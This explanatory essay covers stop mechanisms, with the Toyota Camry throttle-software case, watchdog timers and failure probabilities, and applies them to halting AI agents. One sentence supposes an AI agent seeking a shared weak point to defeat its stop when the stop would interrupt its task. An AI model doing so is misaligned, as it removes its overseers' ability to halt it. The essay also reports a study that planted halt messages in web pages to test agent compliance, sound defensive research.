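# Stop mechanisms for AI agents: lessons from failed overrides in vehicles and industrial controllers

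## What a stop mechanism is and how engineers judge one

A stop mechanism lets a person or a second system end what a machine or a program is doing. Examples include the red button beside an escalator, the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant, and the command that halts an AI agent (a program in which a language model acts through software tools, accounts and servers). Engineers call such a command an *override* when it should take priority over the controller in charge. On many machines, the stop button only sends a signal to the computer that runs the motor, so the motor stops only if that computer still works. As a result, the button often depends on the same software that has failed.

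Designers who route a stop through the computer that runs the motor do so largely to save money. That computer is already wired to the motor and can slow it smoothly, so the cheapest stop is one more input to it. There are also sound engineering reasons. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, notes that safety functions inside a motor's drive unit need fewer parts and less wiring than an external monitor. They also react faster, and with a very fast motor an external monitor may act too late to prevent an injury. But the built-in functions the guide describes run on two processors, each with its own way of shutting the motor off. Without the second shut-off, a built-in stop works well in normal operation but may fail when the computer malfunctions.

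A fault of this kind ended the Clementine spacecraft's mission in 1994. Jack Ganssle, in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, recounts that on 7 May one of its processors hit an arithmetic error of a sort it had handled some 3,000 times before, and the data reaching the ground soon froze. Controllers spent 20 minutes sending software resets, to no effect. They finally brought the craft back with a hardware reset, which did not need the processor's software to be running. By then the hung processor had apparently been firing one or more thrusters, and the craft was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute with almost no fuel left. The designers had written a timeout to shut off runaway thrusters, but it ran as code on the same processor and hung too.

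### From the decision to the actuator

Engineers therefore examine the whole *stop path*, which is everything between the decision to stop and the end of the harmful activity, not just the button. On a machine, the path runs from a sensor or a person, through a signal and some logic, to an actuator. For example, when a worker opens the hinged guard on a lathe, a switch changes state and a wire carries the change to a safety controller. The controller applies a fixed rule (guard open, so no power) and switches its output. This releases a contactor, a heavy relay that disconnects the motor, and the spindle coasts to rest. If the contactor sticks, the spindle keeps turning even if every earlier part of the path worked correctly.

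A path can also fail at its first link, when nobody decides to use the stop button. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), describes an accident at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked button nearby, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

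An AI agent also has a stop path, but more of it is hidden. The *model* takes in text and produces text, including requests to use tools. The *agent harness* is the program that runs the model in a loop, passes it messages and carries out its tool calls. The *tools* send mail, edit files or run commands. *Credentials*, such as passwords and access keys, authorize those commands on outside services. The work happens on *servers*, which often belong to other companies.

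Suppose an agent is deleting old files from a company's cloud storage, picks the wrong folder, and its user types "stop". The harness may hold the message until the current tool call returns. It then adds the message to the text that the model reads, and the deletions end only if the model's next output contains no tool call. This stop therefore depends on the same model that made the mistake. The user could instead kill the harness, which doesn't require the model's cooperation, but the storage company's servers will still carry out any bulk deletion they have already accepted. Revoking the agent's credentials blocks new requests but may also leave the accepted deletion running. To be sure of ending it, someone has to cancel the job on the server. Perez warns of this situation, in which a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires that people be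 able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez objects that such provisions seldom specify who may press the button, when, or what counts as safe. They also don't specify which part of the system the button must act on.

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied stop signals that depend on the model's response. They distinguish two ways such a signal can fail: it may never reach the agent (delivery), or the agent may read it and continue (compliance). They tested compliance by planting halt messages in web pages that agents visited during harmful tasks, using 550 attack prompts across eight scenarios. Every agent that had not already refused the task saw the message. Whether it then halted was probabilistic and depended strongly on the underlying model, and all the messages also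 disrupted agents doing legitimate work. The halt rates do not apply to users stopping their own agents, because these messages came from a website's owner to a stranger's agent, but a user's stop message would also fail if the model did not comply. Lee and colleagues wanted to give AI the equivalent of an industrial kill switch, which they describe as located outside the process it halts. However, a message in a web page still stops an agent only if the model complies.

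### The vocabulary of failure

The guard switch on the lathe is an *interlock*, a device or check that makes a dangerous action impossible unless set conditions hold. In this case, the spindle cannot spin unless the guard is closed. The *safe state* is the condition a system should reach when stopped. For the lathe, this is a motor without power. For a hoist, it is a load that stays where it is. Cutting power to the hoist's motor can drop the load unless a brake holds it, which is why Werner and colleagues count the brake as part of the safety function on vertical axes.

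A *single-point failure* is one fault that by itself defeats the safety function, such as a lone contactor whose contacts weld together. Adding a second contactor helps only to the extent that the two have *independence*, meaning that they share no part, input, power, credential or code whose failure would disable both. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Mary Ann Lundteigen and Marvin Rausand, gives the example of a storage tank. One control system meters the filling. A *safety instrumented system*, a separate controller that shuts the process down when the process crosses a limit, has its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve, so a control valve that opens by mistake does not disable the protection against overfilling.

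When safeguards are not independent, one event can disable several that the designers had counted as separate. This is called a *common-cause failure*. For example, if two pressure sensors share a pipe connection and solids plug it, neither sensor can measure the pressure in the pipe. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a companion set of lectures by Rausand and Lundteigen, splits the cause into a root cause (here the solids) and a coupling factor (the shared connection). Its list of coupling factors, which includes shared software, maintenance staff, procedures and location, is useful for checking whether duplicate safeguards are independent.

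Faults in a stop path also tend to go unnoticed. A shutdown valve may sit open for years, and if it has seized, no one finds out until it needs to close. Engineers therefore use a *proof test*, which periodically exercises the whole stop path to find hidden faults. For the valve, checking the indicator lamp is not enough; someone has to trip the sensor and watch the valve close.

### Watchdog timers

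A *watchdog* is a timer or supervisor that resets or stops a system when it doesn't receive the expected signs that the system is working. It is usually a hardware counter that counts down to zero. The software has to keep setting the counter back to its starting value before it runs out, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the processor or switches its outputs to a safe state.

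A watchdog's protection depends on which software kicks it. A controller typically runs many tasks at once, such as reading a pedal and moving a valve, and one task can fail while the others continue. In *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014), the embedded-software specialist Philip Koopman sets the rule that every task must contribute to the kick. A common shortcut breaks this rule by kicking the watchdog from a timer interrupt, a short routine that the hardware triggers at fixed intervals whatever the main program is doing. If the watchdog trips after 250 milliseconds without a kick and the interrupt kicks it every 200, the main program can hang permanently without tripping it. In *Top Two Mistakes With Watchdog Timers* (2010), Koopman had called this shortcut in some ways worse than no watchdog, because it makes people think they are protected. Expert witnesses alleged a flaw of this kind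 in Toyota's electronic throttle.

If the lowest-priority task kicks the watchdog, the watchdog can catch other tasks that take up all the processor time, but it can miss a dead high-priority task, which leaves the lowest-priority task more time to run. In a sound method, each task sets a flag when it finishes its work, and a small routine kicks the watchdog only if every flag is set, then clears them all. The watchdog's interval also matters. An 800-millisecond watchdog guarding a task due every 5 milliseconds reports trouble only when the task is 795 milliseconds late.

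Ganssle adds that the watchdog should not run off the processor's own clock, which can fail, and that the software must have no means of reprogramming it. One of his examples is a gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays. Its code crashed, and the watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter over the source. But the crashed code was still running, and it made the watchdog reopen the shutter while an executive had his head in the beam. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 now also push designers towards watchdogs that run independently of the device they protect and that time its individual tasks.

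Even a faultless watchdog checks only that the tasks are running. Koopman tells a reader of *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* that whether they are doing the right thing is a different type of problem. For example, an AI agent's harness could report every second that it is healthy while the agent deletes the wrong folder.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the power to the actuators goes off at once and the machine coasts. In a category 1 stop, the controller brings the machine to rest under power, and then the power goes off. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on after the machine has stopped.

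An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the risk assessment. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, limits category 2 to changes of operating mode, so an emergency stop cannot use it. The emergency stop must also work in every operating mode and override all other functions. Its command stays in force until someone resets the device at the place where it was triggered, and the reset must not restart the machine.

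Category 1 briefly relies on the controller that may be at fault, because a motor can often brake a heavy machine far faster than friction would. This is tolerable because the power is cut at the end even if the controller fails to brake. Werner and colleagues point to a weakness in the simplest version, where a timer cuts the power after a fixed delay and nothing monitors the braking. The braking can fail unnoticed, and in the worst case the motor speeds up until the timer expires. For a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and can break loose, they consider a stricter version essential, in which a monitor follows the fall in speed and cuts the power as soon as the speed departs from the expected curve.

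Typing "stop" to an AI agent is at best a category 2 stop. The agent may well halt, but its credentials stay valid, its harness keeps running, and no other mechanism stops the model if it continues.

### How often a stop will fail

For plant shutdown systems, engineers put a number on all this, the average *probability of failure on demand*: the chance that the stop does not work at the moment someone needs it. The simple formulas follow from the idea of the hidden fault. Let λ be the rate, per hour, at which a channel (one complete means of stopping) develops dangerous faults that nothing reveals, and let T be the number of hours between proof tests. At t hours after a test, the chance that the channel has already failed is roughly λt. That chance climbs from zero to λT over the interval, so its average is

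λT/2.

With two independent channels, either of which can perform the stop, both must have failed. The chance of that is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3. To allow for common causes, engineers mostly use a model that K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, in which a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from something that takes out both channels together. The average for the pair, as Rausand and Lundteigen give it, then becomes

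((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

The second term has the form of the single-channel formula. The shared cause behaves like one more component on which both channels depend.

Lundteigen and Rausand use a component with λ = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, so T = 8,760 hours and λT = 0.0175. Such a component would pass its test for some 56 years, on average, before the first hidden fault turned up. Putting the same values into the formulas gives these results:

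| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Gain over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | – |
| Two channels, fully independent | 0.0001 | about 86-fold |
| Two channels, β = 0.1 | 0.00096 | about 9-fold |
| Three channels, β = 0.1 | 0.00088 | about 10-fold |

A shared cause behind a tenth of the failures thus removes most of the second channel's expected benefit and accounts for about nine tenths of the remaining risk. A third channel barely helps, because in this model a shared cause disables every channel at once.

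A β of 0.1 is not pessimistic. Designers often set β from a checklist in IEC 61508, which yields between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and found values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. The industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For emergency and process shutdown valves, the estimate rose from 5% to 12%. With the λ and T used above, that increase would cut the gain from a second valve from about 17-fold to about 8-fold. The installations varied widely, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, so these values are averages over good and bad practice.

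A stop is also more likely to fail if it depends on more components or is tested less often. The sensor, logic and final element must all work, so their probabilities of failure add up. If each is a single component with a probability of 0.0088, the stop fails about once in 38 demands. If nobody tests the single channel for ten years, its average probability of failure rises from 0.0088 to about 0.08.

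The formulas hold only if the channels are identical, the failure rate is constant, and proof tests find every fault. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, restricts the single-channel version to stops that face a demand no more than once a year and no more than twice per test interval. Most importantly, the formulas assume that faults are random, like those caused by corrosion, rather than deliberate. An intruder looks for the one part that both channels share, and an AI agent may do the same if the stop would interrupt its task. The chance of failure then depends on whether such a part exists and how hard it is to reach, which handbook failure rates don't measure.

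## Toyota's electronic throttle: safeguards that failed with the software they guarded

The 2005 Toyota Camry had four layers of protection against unintended acceleration, but two software engineers concluded that much of this protection depended on the same program that controlled the throttle. Michael Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, present what his team found in about 18 months with Toyota's source code. Philip Koopman, the watchdog specialist, studied the architecture and Toyota's engineering process but not the code itself, as he notes in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014). Both testified for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Oklahoma, and Toyota disputed that the system was flawed. Barr explains in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that lawyers suing Toyota had retained him. He worked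 in a secure room under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders cannot check most of his findings against the code.

### Two processors and Task X

The throttle is a valve that sets how much air reaches the engine, and so how much power the engine produces. In the Camry, two sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the accelerator pedal, software turns their readings into a command, and an electric motor moves the valve. The software runs on two chips. The main processor controls the engine, and a monitor chip from the supplier Denso checks the main processor. The monitor chip also contains the circuit that converts the sensors' voltages into numbers for both chips.

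The main processor's program has more than 250,000 lines of code, split into 24 tasks that take turns on the processor. Eight of them time the sparks in the four cylinders, for example, and another handles wheel speed. An operating system decides which task runs next, using tables it keeps in memory. All 24 tasks should keep running as long as the engine does.

The most important task appears in the public record only as "Task X" because the court redacted its name. Task X read the accelerator pedal, calculated the throttle command (a number such as 20%), and wrote it to shared memory every 8 milliseconds. A separate motor control task read that number and moved the valve to match. Task X also ran the cruise control and contained most of the main processor's fail-safes. Barr called it "the kitchen-sink" task, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a vehicle-safety firm that published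 the testimony. Koopman reports that the function that calculated the throttle angle was 1,300 lines long and had no unit test plan. It scored 146 on a standard measure of how much code branches, where anything above 50 counts as untestable.

A task *dies* when the operating system stops running it while the rest of the software carries on. If Task X dies, the motor control task still runs and keeps reading the last number that Task X wrote. If that number was 50%, the throttle stays half open, and the accelerator and cruise control switches have no effect. The engine otherwise runs normally because the tasks for fuel and spark still work. Barr compared this partial failure to a phone whose apps all work but whose calls go straight to voicemail.

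### How a single task can die

According to Barr, a single wrong bit in the operating system's tables can kill a task. Bits can change because of a hardware fault, such as radiation striking a memory cell, or because a program writes to the wrong address. Many computers protect against such hardware faults with error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect a flipped bit, but the 2005 Camry's main processor lacked this protection. Barr also listed six types of software defect that can corrupt memory and reported finding all six in Toyota's code.

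One of the six was stack overflow. The stack is the memory where each running function keeps its working data, and it grows when one function calls another and shrinks when a function finishes. The Camry's stack had 4,096 bytes. Toyota had said the program would use at most 41% of it, but Barr calculated 94%, which leaves about 250 bytes. He said Toyota had missed functions that the program called indirectly, left out about 350 library and assembly-language functions, and not counted the space the operating system needs each time it switches between tasks.

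Even the 94% excludes the stack space used by recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions, and adds to the stack each time. Safety rules for car software typically forbid recursion because it makes the stack's maximum depth hard to establish, but Toyota's code used it. Koopman points out that the memory just past the end of the stack held the operating system's data. An overflow could therefore overwrite the tables that keep tasks running. Toyota had assumed that an overflow would always restart the system, which would have been fairly harmless. The cheaper 2005 Corolla checked its stack while running, but the Camry did not.

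These findings show how a task could stop running and that the margin was small, but Barr's slides do not document a stack overflow in a customer's car.

### Mirrored variables, fail-safe modes and the watchdog

The first of the four layers was meant to catch corrupted memory. Toyota's programmers mirrored many important variables, keeping a second copy of each so that a mismatch would reveal the damage. But Barr found that they had not mirrored the operating system's internal tables or the throttle command. A flipped bit in the tables could therefore kill Task X without causing a mismatch, and one in the throttle command could open the throttle, because the motor control task cannot distinguish a corrupted number from a real press of the pedal.

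The two omissions were more dangerous together. When Task X is running, it overwrites a corrupted throttle command within 8 milliseconds, too quickly for the car to speed up noticeably, but if it has stopped, the corrupted command stays in place. Barr argued that one corruption event could both stop Task X and corrupt the command, since a program that writes to wrong addresses may overwrite several memory locations.

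The second layer consisted of five fail-safe modes, all of which ran inside Task X. Three were "limp home" modes, which limited the car when the software detected signs that the pedal sensors were unreliable. A fourth cut the fuel if the engine exceeded 2,500 revolutions a minute when it should have been idling. The fifth turned the engine off after certain serious faults. The fuel cut looks well suited to a stuck throttle, because it should act once the driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, but it would not work if Task X had stopped running. Task X also set most of the diagnostic trouble codes, the fault records that a mechanic reads afterwards, so there would usually be no record that it had stopped.

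Koopman notes that Task X also contained the 2010 Camry's brake override, which gives the brake pedal priority over the accelerator. The override could help a driver whose accelerator pedal had jammed, because Task X would still be running, but it would not work if Task X had stopped.

Koopman explained the general problem to the jury using the concept of a *fault containment region*, a part of a computer enclosed by a barrier that faults cannot cross. A fault can have any effect inside its region, so it may disable a safeguard there, including the one designed to detect it. "Nobody can check their own stuff," he said, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013). He conceded that self-checks catch many faults, perhaps 19 out of 20, but said a system that can kill people needs a second region to catch the rest.

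The third layer was the watchdog. Toyota's software kicked it from a timer interrupt, a shortcut Koopman had warned against, so the kicks continued even if Task X died. The watchdog could detect the death of only one task out of 24, a task that ran every millisecond. Safety Research & Strategies quotes Barr's testimony that the software supervising the watchdog was "incapable of ever detecting the death of a major task".

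Toyota designed that supervisor to detect overload, when the processor has too much work to finish on time. This made it worse at detecting a dead task, because a task that dies reduces the load. By Barr's account, it was also poor at detecting overload, since it tolerated overloads of up to 1.5 seconds. The operating system produced error codes that could reveal a problem with a task, but the software discarded most of them.

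Barr judged the watchdog in Toyota's 2005 Prius to be better than the Camry's, so Toyota could have built a better one. He suggested that cost explains the difference. The Camry's main processor was more than 80% busy at 5,000 revolutions a minute, and running a processor near its limit is usually cheaper than buying a faster one. A watchdog that required every task to finish on time might have tripped often on a processor that busy.

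### The monitor chip and the brake echo check

Only the fourth layer, the monitor chip, was separate hardware. Toyota never reviewed the chip's software and did not have a copy of the source code, which belonged to Denso. Barr's team reviewed it and found three "system guards" that checked whether the throttle was following the throttle command. After Task X dies, the throttle still follows the command, but the command is out of date. The guards could not detect that because they had no information about what the driver wanted.

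The two chips also shared their inputs. The Camry had two pedal sensors so that one could expose a fault in the other, but both signals passed through the same input circuit on the monitor chip. A fault in that circuit could send the main processor two wrong readings that agreed. For this reason, Koopman counted both chips as one fault containment region. In the design he recommended to the jury, each chip reads its own sensors and compares its result with the other's. The chips keep running if they read 15 and 16 degrees, but both shut down or restart if they read 16 and 30.

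One function on the monitor chip could respond to the death of Task X. Engineers called it the *brake echo check*, and in normal driving it works as follows:

1. The driver presses or releases the brake pedal, which changes the state of a switch.
2. The main processor reads the switch and sends its state to the monitor chip. This message is the echo.
3. The monitor chip compares the echo with the real state of the switch.
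4. If the two disagree, the chip cuts engine power, and the engine stalls.

When Task X stops running, the echo stops changing. If the driver's foot is off the brake at that moment, the echo stays at "brake off". When the car surges and the driver brakes, the switch changes to "on". The monitor chip detects the mismatch and cuts the power.

If the driver is already braking, even lightly, when the task dies, the echo is stuck at "brake on", which matches the real state of the switch. Pressing harder changes nothing, because the switch has only two states. The check acts only when the driver fully releases the brake, so that the brake lights go out, which someone in an accelerating car is unlikely to do.

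Pumping the brakes may not help either. A driver who pumps without fully releasing the pedal never changes the brake switch's state. Each pump also uses up engine vacuum that assists the brakes, and an engine with an open throttle replenishes it poorly. Koopman cites government measurements in which holding a car against a fully open throttle took 15 to 44 pounds of force with vacuum assistance, depending on the vehicle, and an average of 175 pounds without it.

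Barr also argued that the check should not stall the engine, because restarting the main processor would have brought Task X back while the car kept its power. Toyota's software expert at the trial defended the check as a fail-safe designed for the purpose. Barr replied that a safeguard designed for this fault would not require the driver to act first, or to release the brake in an emergency.

### What happened when engineers killed the tasks

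Experts for both sides tested Camrys by killing tasks deliberately, and Barr combined their results with his reading of the code. In 15 of 24 cases, the death of a single task went undetected in at least one vehicle test. The responses break down like this:

| What responded to the task's death | Tasks affected | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog restarted the processor | 1-millisecond task | 1 |
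| Another automatic check stalled the engine | "Sigma" task, 8-millisecond task | 2 |
| Engine stalled mechanically | Fuel injection, one crank-angle task | 2 |
| A check acted, but only after the accelerator pedal moved | Motor control, one receiving task | 2 |
| A check acted, but only after the brake pedal changed state | Task X, one receiving task | 2 |
| Nothing, in at least one test | Eight spark tasks, three speed tasks and four others | 15 |

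The watchdog caught one task death in 24, and in four cases the protection depended on what the driver did next. The safeguards missed 15 deaths, but that count doesn't measure how often the car became dangerous. More than half of the 15 were in tasks that time the spark in one cylinder, where the likely result is a rough-running engine. Task X, whose death is the most dangerous, is not among them because the brake echo check can detect it if the brake changes state. Barr was also concerned about combinations of task deaths. Corrupted memory can kill several tasks at once, and 24 tasks that can each be alive or dead allow 2²⁴ − 1, or about 16.8 million, patterns of failure, which is too many to test.

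In one run by the plaintiffs' tester, Steve Loudon, Task X died while the cruise control was set to 68 mph. The throttle stuck open, and the car accelerated through 68 mph and past 90. This lasted for about 30 seconds, and no fail-safe acted. Another of Barr's charts, for a car travelling at about 45 mph, shows the weakness of the brake echo check. The driver was pressing the brake lightly when the task died. The accelerator no longer affected the speed, and no safeguard intervened for more than 30 seconds. The check acted only after the driver's foot had come completely off the brake.

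In all of these tests the engineers injected the fault. The tests establish what the car did once a task had died, and they did not show how often a task dies in ordinary driving. Koopman made a rough estimate of how often hardware faults arise. He took a general figure for electronics of one random fault per chip every 100,000 hours, the favorable end of the published range, and assumed that 2% of such faults are dangerous. That gives 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year, and if each is driven for an hour a day, one model year accumulates about 157 million hours annually. The result is

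157 × 0.2 ≈ 31 dangerous faults a year,

or one every 11.6 days, for each chip in the design.

This estimate covers every dangerous fault in a chip, but a runaway Camry requires one that kills Task X while the throttle is open and that the brake echo check then misses. Neither expert's slides estimate how rare that combination is. The estimate still shows why Toyota's own road tests, which covered about 35 million miles, could easily have missed the problem. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 1.2 million hours of driving, and a fault that arises once in 5 million hours would probably not have occurred in that time.

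### The missing check and the E-Gas concept

Barr described an addition to the monitor chip that would have dealt with a dead Task X by restarting the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. This rule compares the brake with the throttle without relying on the main processor's report about the brake, so it works even if the driver's foot was on the brake pedal all along. A restart brings back all 24 tasks, and at speed the driver would hardly notice more than a brief drop in engine revolutions. Barr put the cost per car at zero because the chip already had the memory, processing time and electrical connections that the rule needed.

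The rule would still have left gaps. The monitor chip would have read the throttle's position through the same shared input circuit that Koopman criticized, and it would not have acted until the driver braked. It could also have restarted the processor when a driver pressed both pedals on purpose, although a brief loss of power from a false alarm is easy to accept.

Barr said that his rule was in line with *E-Gas*, a concept for monitoring electronic throttles that a working group of the German car industry developed. Texas Instruments (2023), which makes chips for such systems, describe it as a well-trusted architecture that can also suit other applications. An engineer who writes as nvdungx, in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, explains its three levels:

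- Level 1 does the work. In a car with an electronic throttle, it reads the pedal and sets the valve.
- Level 2 is separate monitoring software that checks Level 1's inputs, outputs and operation, and reacts if Level 1 goes wrong.
- Level 3 checks that the processor itself is working. It uses an independent module, which can trigger a response without the processor's help.

Level 2 often runs on the same processor as Level 1, so it needs protection from Level 1's faults. Slides from Automotive SPIN (2022) on an electric powertrain call for hardware features such as a memory protection unit, which prevents one program from writing to another's memory. The slides also require independent hardware that can always reach the safe state. In the Camry, by contrast, every task could access 82% of the program's data, according to NASA figures that Koopman cites. Toyota's fail-safe modes did the job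 of Level 2 but ran inside the Level 1 task. Barr's rule resembles a Level 2 check because it compares what the driver does with what the throttle does. But he placed it on the independent chip, where a fault in Task X could not disable it.

Level 3 usually works by question and answer. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) describes an example in which a watchdog on a separate chip sends questions to the processor. If an answer is wrong, too early or too late, the watchdog opens its own emergency switch and the actuator shuts off. The watchdog also checks for signals from set points in the program, so a processor that is running but has skipped part of its work fails the test. Engineers generally expect such a watchdog to have its own clock and power supply, according to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*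 (2023).

Such a system detects the death of Task X only if a correct answer, or one of the expected signals, depends on Task X having run. If a timer interrupt calculated the answers, the watchdog would fail to detect the death, like Toyota's. When Task X has to contribute, its death trips the watchdog whatever the driver is doing with the brake. One of E-Gas's 17 guidelines requires monitoring to be "as far as possible independent of the driver reaction". The brake echo check does not meet that standard, and Barr's rule only partly meets it.

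Another guideline requires the car to test its redundant hardware paths for shutting off power in every driving cycle, meaning each time someone uses the car. This is a proof test at very short intervals. For the single channel in the earlier example, testing before every one-hour drive instead of once a year would cut the average probability of failure on demand from 0.0088 to about one in a million, provided the test operates the real switch and would reveal any fault in it.

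## Toyota in court: how experts argued for a cause without logs

In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury had to consider whether Task X, the program that calculated the Camry's throttle command, had stopped in one Camry just before a fatal crash six years earlier. Engineers could stop Task X deliberately and show what the car did next. Showing that it had stopped before this crash was harder, because the car had kept no record of what its software was doing. The experts argued instead from source code, test cars, skid marks and witnesses. Government engineers had already searched Toyota's throttle system for such a fault without finding one.

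### The NASA inquiry

Complaints about runaway Toyotas rose sharply after a fatal crash in August 2009, which investigators traced to a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars because of trapped or sticking pedals, but many complaints came from drivers whose cars had neither problem. In March 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, asked NASA to examine the electronics.

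NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) covers complaints and warranty records, pedal sensors, cruise control, power supply and electromagnetic interference. NASA's software team used automated tools to search the source code for errors, checked parts of the program's logic exhaustively with a tool called SPIN, and built simulations of the throttle control.

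NASA reported finding no evidence that the electronic throttle was a plausible cause of large, unintended throttle openings. It also confirmed that the throttle system could not disable the brakes. NHTSA concluded that drivers who reported a low-speed surge while braking had most likely pressed the wrong pedal. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, put it more strongly: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period." But Barr pointed out at the Oklahoma trial that NASA's engineers had said they could not rule out a systematic software malfunction, according to *Embedded Expert* (2013), a trade-press report.

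NASA had described such a malfunction in a passage that Barr showed the jury. In it, a single memory corruption opens the throttle, possibly all the way, and goes undetected. The memory hardware reports no error, the idle fuel cut stays off, the software keeps resetting the watchdog timer, and the monitor chip detects no fault. Barr argued that the 2005 Camry met all of these conditions.

He also argued that NASA had worked from wrong information. NASA believed that the main processor's memory had error-correcting hardware, but the memory had none. Toyota had told NASA that stack use was 41%, a figure Barr disputed, and NASA was worried about a stack overflow even at that level. NASA also believed that Toyota's programmers had always mirrored critical variables, and it never received the monitor chip's source code. These points come from an expert for the plaintiffs and don't show that any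 car malfunctioned, but they weaken the inquiry's negative result because NASA had counted on protections that did not exist.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed NHTSA's handling of the complaints and found its decision to close the investigations justified. The committee's report, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (Transportation Research Board, 2012), accepted that some software failures leave no physical trace. But it said an untraceable throttle fault did not satisfactorily explain cases where the driver also reported a sudden and total loss of braking. The brakes were a separate system, so either they failed at the same moment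 or the driver pressed the wrong pedal.

### Bookout v. Toyota

Toyota agreed in April 2011 to let the plaintiffs' experts read its source code. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011) reported that the company was confident the review would end the allegations of an electronic fault. The review instead led to Barr's expert report of more than 800 pages, and a jury in Oklahoma was the first to hear its conclusions.

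The case arose from a crash in September 2007, when Jean Bookout, 76, left Highway 69 in a 2005 Camry and could not stop on the exit ramp. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Neither the floor mat recall nor the sticking pedal recall covered the car. Toyota's lawyers suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and found the brake too late.

Koopman testified about the architecture, arguing that a safety-critical system should not have a single point of failure and that Toyota's had one. Barr then testified about the code and the cause of the crash. Schmitz reported in *Jury Finds Reckless Disregard in Toyota Unintended Acceleration Death* that the jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. That finding allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, but the two sides settled for an undisclosed sum before it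 could do so.

Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict and insisted the car had no flaw, according to Gardner Web's *Toyota Loses Its First Sudden Acceleration Lawsuit*. Toyota had recently won three similar cases, but Barr replied that no earlier jury had heard about the software. The previous cases had taken place before the experts had access to the code, had relied on other theories, or had ended in settlements.

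### From a possible fault to a probable cause

The plaintiffs' argument about the cause had five steps:

1. Corrupted memory can stop Task X and leave the throttle open, and most of the safeguards then do nothing.
2. When testers stopped Task X in real Camrys, the accelerator pedal lost control of the throttle. In some conditions no safeguard acted for 30 seconds or more.
3. Bookout was braking. The car left about 150 feet of skid marks, a figure that Koopman (2014) lists among the plaintiffs' evidence, and Mrs. Schwarz had described an alert driver using the brakes.
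4. The other explanations did not fit. Photographs gave no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and inspections found no mechanical fault. Another expert, McCort, held that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed.
5. A malfunction of the throttle system was therefore more likely than any other cause, and the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not.

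No one showed that a specific bug had occurred that day. Barr told the jury that he could not identify the responsible defects "with 100% certainty". He blamed this on Toyota's design, because restarting the car cleared the fault and the software had not logged the error. The lack of a log hurt Toyota too, since a log could have shown that Task X ran normally until the impact.

The skid marks are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that Bookout braked hard, but she also brakes hard in Toyota's account, after finding the right pedal too late. The stopping distance is better evidence because it bears on whether the throttle was still open while she braked, but interpreting it requires reconstructing the car's speed and how well the brakes were working.

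The fourth step also has to deal with pedal error, which is hard to exclude because it leaves as little trace as a software fault. In a civil trial, the plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than false. With two explanations left, the comparison can be written as

odds of task death over pedal error = (how often task death opens a throttle ÷ how often drivers make this pedal error) × (how well task death fits the evidence ÷ how well pedal error fits it).

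If this kind of pedal error were a thousand times as common as a dead task, the evidence from the crash would have to fit a dead task more than a thousand times as well for that to be the likelier cause. Barr's evidence from the case addresses the fit. He had a mechanism for the death of Task X but no rate, since nobody had observed it in a customer's car. Pedal error has a long record. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) describes an eight-year investigation of some 60 million General Motors cars, which ended in 1986. Nine in ten of the cars that crashed had no cruise control and so no electronic means of opening the throttle. The investigators attributed many of the crashes to drivers who believed they were braking. Complaints fell when carmakers later added an interlock that keeps the gear lever in Park until the driver presses the brake.

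That history mostly concerns cars that surged from a standstill or a very low speed, often in parking lots. Bookout had just come off a highway, so the rate of parking-lot errors is a poor guide to her case.

### What a federal judge let a jury hear

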